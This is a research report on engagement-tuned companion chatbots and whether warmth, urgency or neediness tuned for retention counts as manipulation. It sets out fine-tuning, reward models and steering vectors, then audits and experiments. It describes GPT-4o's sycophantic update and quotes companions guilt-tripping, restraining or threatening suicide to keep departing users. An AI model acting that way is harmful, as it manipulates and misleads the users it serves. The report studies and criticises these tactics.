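# Should tuning a chatbot's warmth, urgency or neediness to keep users count as prohibited manipulation?

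## How companies tune a chatbot's emotional manner, and why

Most chatbots now run on large language models, which have no fixed temperament. A model can answer a lonely user briskly, tenderly, or with a complaint about having waited all day, and the company that runs the product strongly influences which answer the user gets. Affective steering means adjusting the emotions a model expresses, by any technical method. It becomes a legal question when a company does it to raise engagement (how much people use the product) or retention (the share who still use it after a set time, such as 30 days). The European Union bans some manipulative uses of AI outright, and consumer law in both Europe and the United States forbids various kinds of deception and pressure. It is much less clear whether any of these rules apply to a company that makes its chatbot more affectionate to keep users.

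Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a lasting relationship with an AI character. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, offer answers, though many people also bring them their troubles. In both kinds of product, the operator, meaning the company that runs it, has most of the control over the model's manner. Users have some control too. ChatGPT accepts custom instructions, and Character.AI had more than eighteen million user-written characters by May 2026, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), a guide for the advertising trade. But those characters run on a model whose habits the operator has already set.

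### The methods

The cheapest way to set a chatbot's emotional manner is to describe it in a system prompt, which is text that the operator places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A character card does the same for one persona, giving its name, traits, history and way of speaking. An operator who wants a clingy character can write that the character hates goodbyes, and the change takes effect at once.

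Models do not always follow their prompts. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured this on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When testers mildly provoked the characters, an early version of the model broke its character instructions 26.6% of the time. Six versions later, it did so 5.8% of the time. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes every character's instructions more effective, whatever they contain.

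Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the result. Two passes through the data produced most of the effect. Four of the models had openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tuned through a service that OpenAI sells to customers, so a company can change a model's manner without owning the model. The warmer models also made more errors, which was the side effect under study. Putting the same warmth instructions in a system prompt instead led to a smaller and less consistent rise in errors.

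Neither method requires data about users, but the kind of reward model that matters most for retention does. It is a separate model that scores possible replies by predicting what a user will do after reading them. Without naming any emotion, the operator can have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot itself until it tends to produce high-scoring replies.

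Steering vectors are the closest thing to a literal dial for a chatbot's manner. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called internal activations, before producing words. Researchers can find a direction among those numbers that corresponds to a trait, then add or subtract it while the model runs. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built a vector for "relationship-seeking", which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. A multiplier of +1 made Meta's Llama model most sociable, −1 made it cold and formal, and 0 left it unchanged. In a calibration study with 297 people, the trait increased linearly with the multiplier and the text stayed coherent. Users also can't easily override the setting with instructions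 in the chat.

Kirk and colleagues made their steering vector for research, though any company that hosts an open-weight model could build one. They also used it as a benchmark for 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale without anyone needing a steering vector to raise it, and the median 2025 model was as relationship-seeking as Llama would be with a multiplier of about 0.28.

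Some of the tuning happens outside the model. Rijo lists cues that court filings of December 2024 attributed to Character.AI, including typing indicators, programmed pauses and a voice that says "um". Memory gives a character something to be affectionate about. In a companion game released in March 2026, everything the player's character does becomes a stored memory, and Deconstructor of Fun's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed* treats the growing store as a reason to come back. Unprompted messages reach people who have already left, and a companion character sends them as both app and friend. *7 Ways AI Native Companies Can Improve Retention*, from the venture capital firm a16z, advises founders that notifications make a product stickier but that the apparent sender matters, because people may find a greeting from an app annoying but react differently to news from a friend.

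### How a retention target reaches the model

Retention is a poor signal to train on directly. Measured at 30 days, it gives one yes-or-no result per person, a month late, with no indication of which of perhaps hundreds of messages affected it. So engineers look for a faster measure that correlates with retention.

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters, published its method early. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from GPT-J, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then trained a reward model on Chai's own chat logs, which needed no hand labeling. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies at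 a time and showed the user only the one that the reward model scored highest.

Chai ran a thirty-day A/B test to find out whether this kept people. It randomly assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000, gave each group a different version of the chatbot, and compared what they did. The baseline version had no reward model but was otherwise the same.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
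|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, and Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying retention rates. The margins on the retention figures are about four and a half points either way. The paper is also rough, with placeholders where some numbers should be and a figure in the abstract, conversations up to 70% longer, that matches no experiment in the body. The thirty-day test is the best part of the paper. The signal in the middle row hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much as the signal that did lengthen them, so different things apparently bring people back and keep them typing.

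Chai did not specify any emotion in this process, and Irvine and colleagues do not report how the tone of the replies changed. If users tended to keep chatting after an endearment or a plea, the reward model would have favoured replies containing them, even if nobody at the company noticed.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, engineers at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a plentiful signal that tracked retention and chose the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in the second week. The engineers trained a reward model to predict hearts and gave it a weight alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test on at least a million prompts per version, the heaviest weighting brought 28% more hearts and a 16%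 drop on the helpfulness measure. The most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The same version also started saying goodbye too much. People tend to give hearts at the end of a chat, so the model learned to end chats, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This shows that a chatbot's manner depends heavily on the signal used to train it. Training on hearts made the model cheerful but too quick to end chats, while training on the number of further messages would push it to prolong them.

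A company that trains on none of these signals can still end up with a chatbot tuned to retain users. Operators use A/B tests to decide which version of a model to release, and the post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that this implicitly optimises for retention. If a company builds enough versions and keeps whichever one people use most, the product drifts towards whatever keeps people using it. How far it drifts depends on whether anyone at the company can reject the version that wins the test.

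### GPT-4o in April 2025

In one well-documented case, OpenAI changed its chatbot's emotional manner without anyone deciding to. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. More seriously, by the company's own account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

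OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the chatbot's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked good alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Memory of past chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

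OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked fine, and in the A/B test users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the users. By Sunday the 27th the mistake was plain, so staff changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

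This account comes entirely from OpenAI. It does not describe a retention target, and thumbs-up ratings don't measure whether users return. The emotional manner of a very widely used product changed sharply for a few days, though nobody had asked for the change. A company that deliberately makes its chatbot needy is a different case, and a law based on intent would have to treat the two differently.

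### What companies disclosed in 2026

Companion chatbot companies rarely disclose what they reward their models for, according to *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of how these chatbots respond to vulnerable users. Two companies did say a good deal about this in 2026.

Meta was blunter about its goal, which Nie and colleagues define as improving engagement. They split engagement into breadth (roughly, how many days people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them if they used them at all). After July 2024, the company tested eight successive versions on the public, each in a seven-day A/B test. Seven raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The main reward in training came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The company also used predictions of user behaviour, such as the chance that the user would write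 again within ten minutes, to help pick training examples.

Meta kept those behavioural predictions out of reinforcement learning because they were too easy to game. Users often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on the clicks would learn to flatter. Nie and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the same problem with GPT-4o. The share of replies with positive sentiment still rose from about 45% to 60% over the whole programme, which they count as an improvement. They may well be right, but a week of engagement data isn't enough to tell.

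The second disclosure comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict 39 things about a user's later behaviour, from voicing an insight to coming back within days. The researchers combined 26 of these into one score and trained the chatbot to raise it. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, retention at day seven rose by 2.6 percentage points.

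In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, training the chatbot only towards predicted return visits gave about half the gain of the combined score, while rewarding it only for getting the user to agree with it gave 95% of that gain. Simulated users in the agreement case also wrote shorter messages and disclosed less about themselves. The team treats this result as sycophancy and chose not to deploy the chatbot trained this way. Simulated users are not people, and the team trusts the ranking of these results more than their size. Still, if the ranking holds, an operator who cares only about retention can get nearly all of the gain by training a chatbot to win agreement. Zhu and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that "the same machinery would serve an unconstrained engagement objective".

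Slingshot has a legitimate reason to want users to return, since people don't benefit from a mental-health service they have stopped using. A rise in retention is therefore weak evidence of manipulation on its own, without knowing what caused it.

### Why retention pays

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to tune a chatbot to keep users. Companion apps give most of their product away. Rijo cites research putting paying subscribers below 5% of users across the category, and Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month. Revenue per download in mid-2025 was $1.18, too little for a company to keep buying new users to replace those who leave. Leaving is easy because there are many alternatives. At the time, 337 companion apps were earning money, 128 of them launched that year, and the top tenth took 89% of the revenue. Keeping a user for another month is therefore one of the most valuable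 things such a company can do.

Advertising adds to the pressure because it makes free users valuable too. In January 2026 OpenAI announced advertising on ChatGPT's free tier. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper calling for EU limits on such advertising, Goutbeek (2026) argues that longer and more intimate conversations both make an advertising-funded chatbot more profitable. Goutbeek also argues that people stay on a social network because their friends are there, whereas chatbot companies have to rely on users' attachment to the character to keep them from switching to a competitor. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in favour of a newer model, attached users protested and the company brought it back within days.

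OpenAI has promised to label advertisements and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers. Goutbeek argues from incentives that such promises tend to weaken under financial pressure, as Facebook's did. The argument gives a reason to expect companies to cultivate attachment, but it doesn't show that any company has done so for advertisers.

### Provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in a professional capacity. If a hotel puts a software firm's ready-made chatbot on its website, with the firm's name still on it, the firm is the provider, the hotel is the deployer, and a guest who chats with it is neither.

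A companion company is usually both provider and deployer. Chai fine-tuned a model that others had built, added a reward model and offered the result as Chai. Slingshot fine-tunes a base model that it does not name and offers the result as Ash. Such a company is a provider because it develops a system and markets it under its own name. It is also a deployer because it runs the system as a business, under its own authority. The firm that built the underlying model may have obligations too, but it did not choose how the character behaves when a user says goodnight.

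### An invented app

Real companies rarely disclose enough to test a law against, so this report uses an invented companion app, Pellam, whose details are all known. Its operator fine-tuned an open-weight model and sells it under the Pellam name to adults in the European Union and the United States. Users chat by text, either for free or with a monthly subscription. The operator is both provider and deployer.

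Pellam has three settings:

- **Warmth** adds affection. The character uses pet names, praises the user and writes that it has been thinking about them.
- **Urgency** acts when the user tries to leave. The character writes "don't go yet, I have something to tell you", a cousin of the farewell tactics that Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes in real apps.
- **Neediness** has the character say that it suffers when the user leaves it alone.

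The operator of the chatbot Pellam set its warmth by fine-tuning on affectionate dialogue, and its urgency and neediness with lines in the system prompt. It then ran a test on two groups of 10,000 new users, raising all three settings for one group. After 30 days, 24% of that group were still using Pellam, compared with 20% of the other group. The operator then raised the settings for everybody without telling the users.

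An increase of four points from a base of 20 is a relative gain of a fifth, which falls between the weakest and strongest of Chai's results. The groups were large enough that chance is not a plausible explanation. But the operator changed three settings at once, so it does not know which of them worked. Warmth may have produced the whole gain while neediness drove some people away. The change kept about 400 people in the test group who would otherwise have left, but the operator never asked them whether they stayed because they enjoyed the chatbot's company or because they felt bad about leaving.

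## Audits of companion apps and tests of their farewell messages

Pellam's urgency setting takes effect when a user tries to leave, the moment researchers have studied most closely in real apps. The main study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), is a Harvard working paper that combines an audit of six apps with three experiments. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas explains that they chose this moment because a goodbye makes it very clear that the user wants to go. An auditor can therefore see when a reply works against the user's wishes without having to guess them.

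### How often people say goodbye

Users can leave a chatbot by closing the app, so the team first checked how often they say goodbye. The team searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 chats with a wellbeing companion called Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 chats from an earlier study of loneliness.

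In the longest conversations the share passed 50%, and De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving. That is plausible, but the team searched whole conversations and not just their endings, so longer ones had more chances to include a word like "bye". None of the chats came from Replika, Character.AI or the other big commercial apps, whose users may behave differently.

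### What the apps reply

For the audit, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, with a fresh account or conversation each time so that no character could draw on an earlier chat. Two of the researchers then read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, agreeing almost every time.

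| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
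| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

The rates varied widely by app. PolyBuzz's characters used at least one tactic in 59% of their replies and Talkie's in 57%, followed by Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish used none in 200 replies, as the researchers had predicted, so a companion app can respond to a goodbye without these tactics. Flourish is run as a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, and at the time it had no advertising or paid extras. Because it differs from the other five in both purpose and business model, it's impossible to tell from this one app which of these made the difference.

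Chai published its method of rewarding replies that kept users talking, yet its characters tried to keep users from leaving less often than those of the other four commercial apps. This complicates any simple link between training for engagement and clingy farewells. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. Rewarding continued conversation may also have most of its effect long before users say goodbye.

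The paper gives more than one figure for the overall share of manipulative replies. It is 43% in the abstract, apparently left over from an earlier version, and "nearly half" in the closing discussion. The counts in the body come to 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) excluding Flourish, or 31% including it. A later summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives "over one-third", which is consistent with the 37.4%. The abstract also mentions four preregistered experiments, but the body reports three.

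How alarming the 37.4% rate is depends on what one counts as manipulation. Premature exit, the most common of the six tactics, includes lines such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say at the door. Without that tactic, about a quarter of the replies from the five commercial apps would still count as manipulative, including about 50 in which a character physically or verbally forbade the user to leave. These replies came after only four exchanges with a new user.

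### What the replies do to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether farewell messages work on people, which an audit with a simulated user can't measure. They built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and recruited American adults online to chat with it.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people each talked to Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person a scripted reply, which was either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. They did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. After the reply, a large button appeared, and people could press it to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. They did not know that staying would earn them a small bonus.

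In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a two-line exchange from a fictional app and rated how they would react. The table shows both sets of results side by side, with ratings on a 100-point scale.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 | 17 |
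| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 | 17 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 | 31 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The headline result, engagement up to 14 times higher, comes from the fear-of-missing-out tactic, which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is large because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral farewell. The strongest tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds.

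Those extra messages were often attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of the people had repeated that they were going. About 43% were polite, even to a character that had just begged or grabbed them. One person, asked "Don't I matter to you at all?", replied with reassurance. About 15% pushed back with messages like "weirdo..." or "Are you threatening me?", which also count towards an engagement metric.

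The team also asked people how they had felt when the reply arrived, and estimated how much of each tactic's effect passed through each feeling. Curiosity explained part of the effect of fear of missing out, because people wanted to hear the "one more thing". Anger explained part of the extra messages and words for every tactic, but none of the extra time, which suggests that people sent short bursts of protest. Guilt explained none of the effects, perhaps because people had met the character only a quarter of an hour earlier. Enjoyment explained none of them either, which is the most important result for the legal question, since it weakens the defence that people stay because they like it. This result is less secure than the effect on messages, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could only measure the feelings, and only after the chat.

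A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the curiosity hook depends on an existing relationship with the chatbot. The hook kept people chatting equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Average enjoyment was the same with the hook as with a neutral goodbye (about 57 out of 100), while curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher. Fifteen minutes is still very short, so the experiment can't show how a character's plea affects someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

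In the last experiment, restraint and emotional neglect carried a risk for the company, making people much more inclined to quit and to say that it deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out raised none of the ratings by a statistically reliable amount. I put little weight on the liability ratings, because even "Okay. That's all for now" scored 58 and these are laypeople's opinions about a fictional company. The intention to quit is more informative, though people don't always do what they say they will.

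Two of Pellam's settings correspond to tactics in this study. Its urgency line, "don't go yet, I have something to tell you", is a fear-of-missing-out hook, and its neediness matches what the study calls emotional neglect. On these results, urgency would keep departing users longest and lose the operator almost no goodwill, while neediness would do the least to keep them and would drive many away. An operator that ran enough tests would probably keep the urgency and drop the neediness, but a regulator that relied on complaints would hear mostly about neediness.

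De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out. The ratings only partly support this, because people scored every tactic, including this one, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They seem to have noticed the manipulation without minding it much. Noticing may still help, since Harvard VPAL reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat when they perceive a manipulative intent.

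### Pressure elsewhere in the apps

Farewells are a small part of what a companion app does to keep users. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined five apps from first launch to cancelled subscription. They started from a list of more than 130 and chose the most widely used ones that centre on simulated relationships and let users customise the characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script in each app, setting up an account, using the free features and then paying. The script included absences of 4 and 25 hours to see what the app would send. Two researchers independently annotated the recordings of the free and paid stages, then compared their annotations.

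The annotators recorded 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. The totals ranged from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. Most of the patterns had little to do with emotion. In 87 cases the app hid or garbled information, often about prices, and in 100 it pushed users toward one option, typically with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 fitted neither group, and the annotators disagreed about these twice as often as usual, partly because they could not decide when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

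Most of the emotional material is in the 171 instances of anthropomorphism, where the app presented a character as human-like. Most commonly, the app gave the character feelings, desires or other inner states. Characters claimed a bond with users very early and said they missed users who had been away. Linky, Paradot and Replika also turn the relationship into a game with levels, some of which unlock more "intimacy". In Replika, the character's avatar stands behind the subscription screen and reacts happily when the user buys it something.

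Rauh and colleagues also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's and Linky's asked for reasons. HiWaifu's was slightly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression. A single message per app shows only that such replies occur, but the test usefully extends the farewell audit because the user was ending a paid service and not just a chat.

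These are raw counts, and an app with more screens gives annotators more to mark, so Replika's 63 doesn't mean it is worse than Nomi. Not all users object to what the annotators marked, either. The team searched app-store reviews and found human-likeness mentioned more often in praise than in complaints.

Both audits cover new users only. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) offers some evidence about later use. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and most shared parts of their chat logs. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their companions, so the study can't be used to estimate how common these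 behaviors are.

A related workshop paper, *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, connects the behaviour to money. One user noticed that arguments with the companion quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". Another described a character that would suddenly write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. This user sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, then felt bad about erasing the first one.

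For a map of what else to look for, there is *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. They went through existing catalogues of dark patterns and kept 37 that could apply to chatbots, in five groups:

- exploiting data and memory
- misleading information
- reducing autonomy to raise engagement
- false social and emotional connection
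- pressure to spend money

Affective steering falls mostly in the fourth group. That group includes "playacting" (a character claims to have watched a film, or to be disappointed that the user is leaving) and "agents playing on emotion", which makes the user feel responsible for a character's distress. The list includes both existing and possible patterns. The paper illustrates many with screenshots, but it reports no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments and states that nobody has yet observed a chatbot making users pay to avoid losing a relationship. Because designers use "dark pattern" more broadly than lawyers do, as the paper warns, inclusion on the list of 37 doesn't indicate that a practice is illegal.

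### Tests of the models themselves

Benchmarks test the language model directly, outside any app, using standard prompts. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one for companionship, *INTIMA*. They derived 31 user behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, from 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional experiences with chatbots. They then had language models write 368 user messages, each showing one of these behaviours. Another model labels each reply from the model being tested. Flattery, claims of feeling, discouraging human contact and prolonging the chat count as reinforcing companionship. Admitting to being a machine or pointing the user to other people counts as keeping a boundary.

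Kaffee and colleagues tested four general-purpose models, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they kept boundaries. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma answered that this meant "so much" to it, while Claude gently encouraged the user to look after their human relationships as well. *INTIMA* sets a low bar for some of its labels, since a follow-up question can count as a retention strategy. DarkBench, a broader benchmark that tests language models for many kinds of dark patterns, partly inspired these labels.

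*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies *INTIMA*'s labels to conversations in which simulated users disclose personal matters, and uses three judges instead of one. All three judges disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases, so the labels are at least fairly repeatable. *CompanionBench* (2026) is meant to distinguish real support from a warm tone. It tests models in Chinese and English with a simulated user whose disclosures depend on how the model responds. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. If that holds for real users, a character can seem very close to someone while giving them little help.

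The four models in *INTIMA* were not companion products. A company that builds a companion on such a model starts with one that already tends to encourage attachment, even before the company writes any instructions.

### Who chose the words

An audit can show what a character wrote and how often, but not why. When a character on PolyBuzz pleads with a user to stay, the operator may have asked for that in the system prompt. A user may have written the character to be clingy, since the auditors picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. A reward model may have learned that pleading gets replies. Or the underlying model may have learned it from novels and chat logs, in which people often protest when someone leaves. De Freitas and colleagues leave open both the cause and whether the designers know how common the tactics are.

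Joshi and colleagues accept that a chatbot can produce dark patterns unintentionally, but they argue that differences between platforms point to design choices. The gap between PolyBuzz's 59% and Flourish's zero gives their argument some support, but the apps also differ in their underlying models and characters. Researchers could check by sending the same goodbyes to an untuned model and counting how often it tries to keep the user from leaving, but the farewell audit has no such baseline.

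Rauh and colleagues offer a partial workaround for the problem. They traced 67 of their 171 instances of anthropomorphism to the interface and 84 to the model's output, and could not classify the other 20. Someone at the company had to build a relationship level or put an avatar on a subscription screen, so intent is much easier to infer from these interface features than from a sentence a model generated.

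The gap matters because some legal rules depend on a company's purpose and others on the effect of what it does. For a rule about effects, the audit shows that the messages exist in real products, and the experiments show that the same messages delay people who are trying to leave. For a rule about purpose, an investigator would need the system prompt, the reward definition, the A/B test results and what staff wrote about them. Pellam's urgency would be easy to prove with those records, because the operator wrote it into the prompt. If the same line had emerged from training, there would be no instruction to find, and the case would depend on whether the operator saw what the model was doing and released it anyway.

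Published audits make it harder for operators to claim ignorance. An operator that has read that its characters obstruct more than half of all goodbyes, and that another app's never do, knows about the behaviour and knows that it is avoidable. Auditors could repeat the same 200 goodbyes a year later to see whether the rate had changed. An unchanged rate would be evidence that the operator was content to keep the tactic, though not proof that it wanted the tactic in the first place.

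## Experiments that vary how warm or attached a chatbot is

The farewell experiments changed a single message at the end of a short chat. Other researchers have changed a chatbot's whole manner, sometimes for a month, and followed the people who talked to it. Their results help answer three questions that the law treats separately: whether people stay longer, whether they make worse decisions, and whether they are harmed. The answers can differ, because someone can spend an extra hour a week with a chatbot but make the same decisions and feel fine.

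### A month at five settings

In the spring of 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran a trial on British adults that is the closest thing to a controlled test of Pellam's warmth setting. They used their steering vector to control how sociable the chatbot was.

To build the vector, the researchers first had three language models write test situations, each with one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that kept its distance. After filtering out weak cases and splitting longer conversations into turns, they had 16,141 pairs of replies.

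Next came the search for the vector. The team left the language model itself unchanged and looked for one list of numbers that made the relationship-seeking replies more probable when added to the model's activations, and less probable when subtracted. A candidate scored well if adding it raised the log-probability of the seeking reply by much more than that of the distant one. The researchers trained 32 candidates on two sizes of Llama and kept one from the larger model, which changed the chatbot's manner strongly at little cost to coherence. In use, the arithmetic is simple:

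new activation = old activation + λ × vector

Here λ is the multiplier.

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 people to match the UK census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1, with about 400 people at each value. People chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives and half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later.

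The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above zero) with people who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below zero). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not statistically reliable) |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 |
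| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People found the sociable versions more engaging, but mostly at the start. The gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth because people tired of the sociable chatbot and grew fonder of the distant one. A company that chooses a model on first impressions will therefore tend to overrate friendliness.

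Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a λ of 0.5 and fell at 1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may have put people off. An operator that kept raising warmth while tracking engagement would probably stop near the setting at which people become most attached. The median model of 2025, at 0.28, was already more than halfway to 0.5.

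Attachment developed differently from liking. To measure separation distress, the study had people rate the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" each Friday. The scores rose by about two points a week overall, and faster with the sociable versions, even as people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern familiar from addiction research. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, which is naturally sadder than a weekend break.

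Because people may misreport their feelings, the team also tested their behaviour. At the end, people learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but 44% chose to do so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of chats as after a single session. Moderately sociable chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got surprisingly many, so the sociable and distant versions did not differ reliably on average.

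Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness had risen or fallen over the month. In 23% of cases, people had come to like the chatbot less but miss it more, which the team calls a dependency profile. For every 23 people who got a sociable chatbot instead of a distant one, one extra person had this profile, a difference of about four percentage points. This figure of 23 is the "number needed to harm", which is one divided by the difference in risk between two groups. The number was 11 when the team compared people who had a sociable chatbot and discussed emotional topics with people who had a distant chatbot and discussed politics. "Dependency" is a strong word for this profile. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness are enough, and nobody assessed these people clinically.

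The month of chatbot use had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing into two scores, for emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health between sociable and distant chatbots was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect over four weeks. People felt slightly better right after talking to a sociable chatbot, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

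The trial has two limitations as evidence about Pellam. It mainly compares chatbots made friendlier than normal with chatbots made colder than normal, whereas Pellam's operator made a smaller change, starting from an ordinary manner and turning it up. The researchers also didn't build the vector to make a chatbot plead with people who are leaving or complain of being left alone, so the trial tests something like Pellam's warmth but hardly tests its urgency or neediness.

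### Time spent and the wish to return

The steering trial can't show whether a sociable chatbot keeps people using it longer, because the researchers paid everyone £12 an hour to take part. About nine in ten finished, with no difference between versions. Kirk and colleagues also ran a weekly task about people's willingness to continue with the study, but they plan to report those results in a separate paper.

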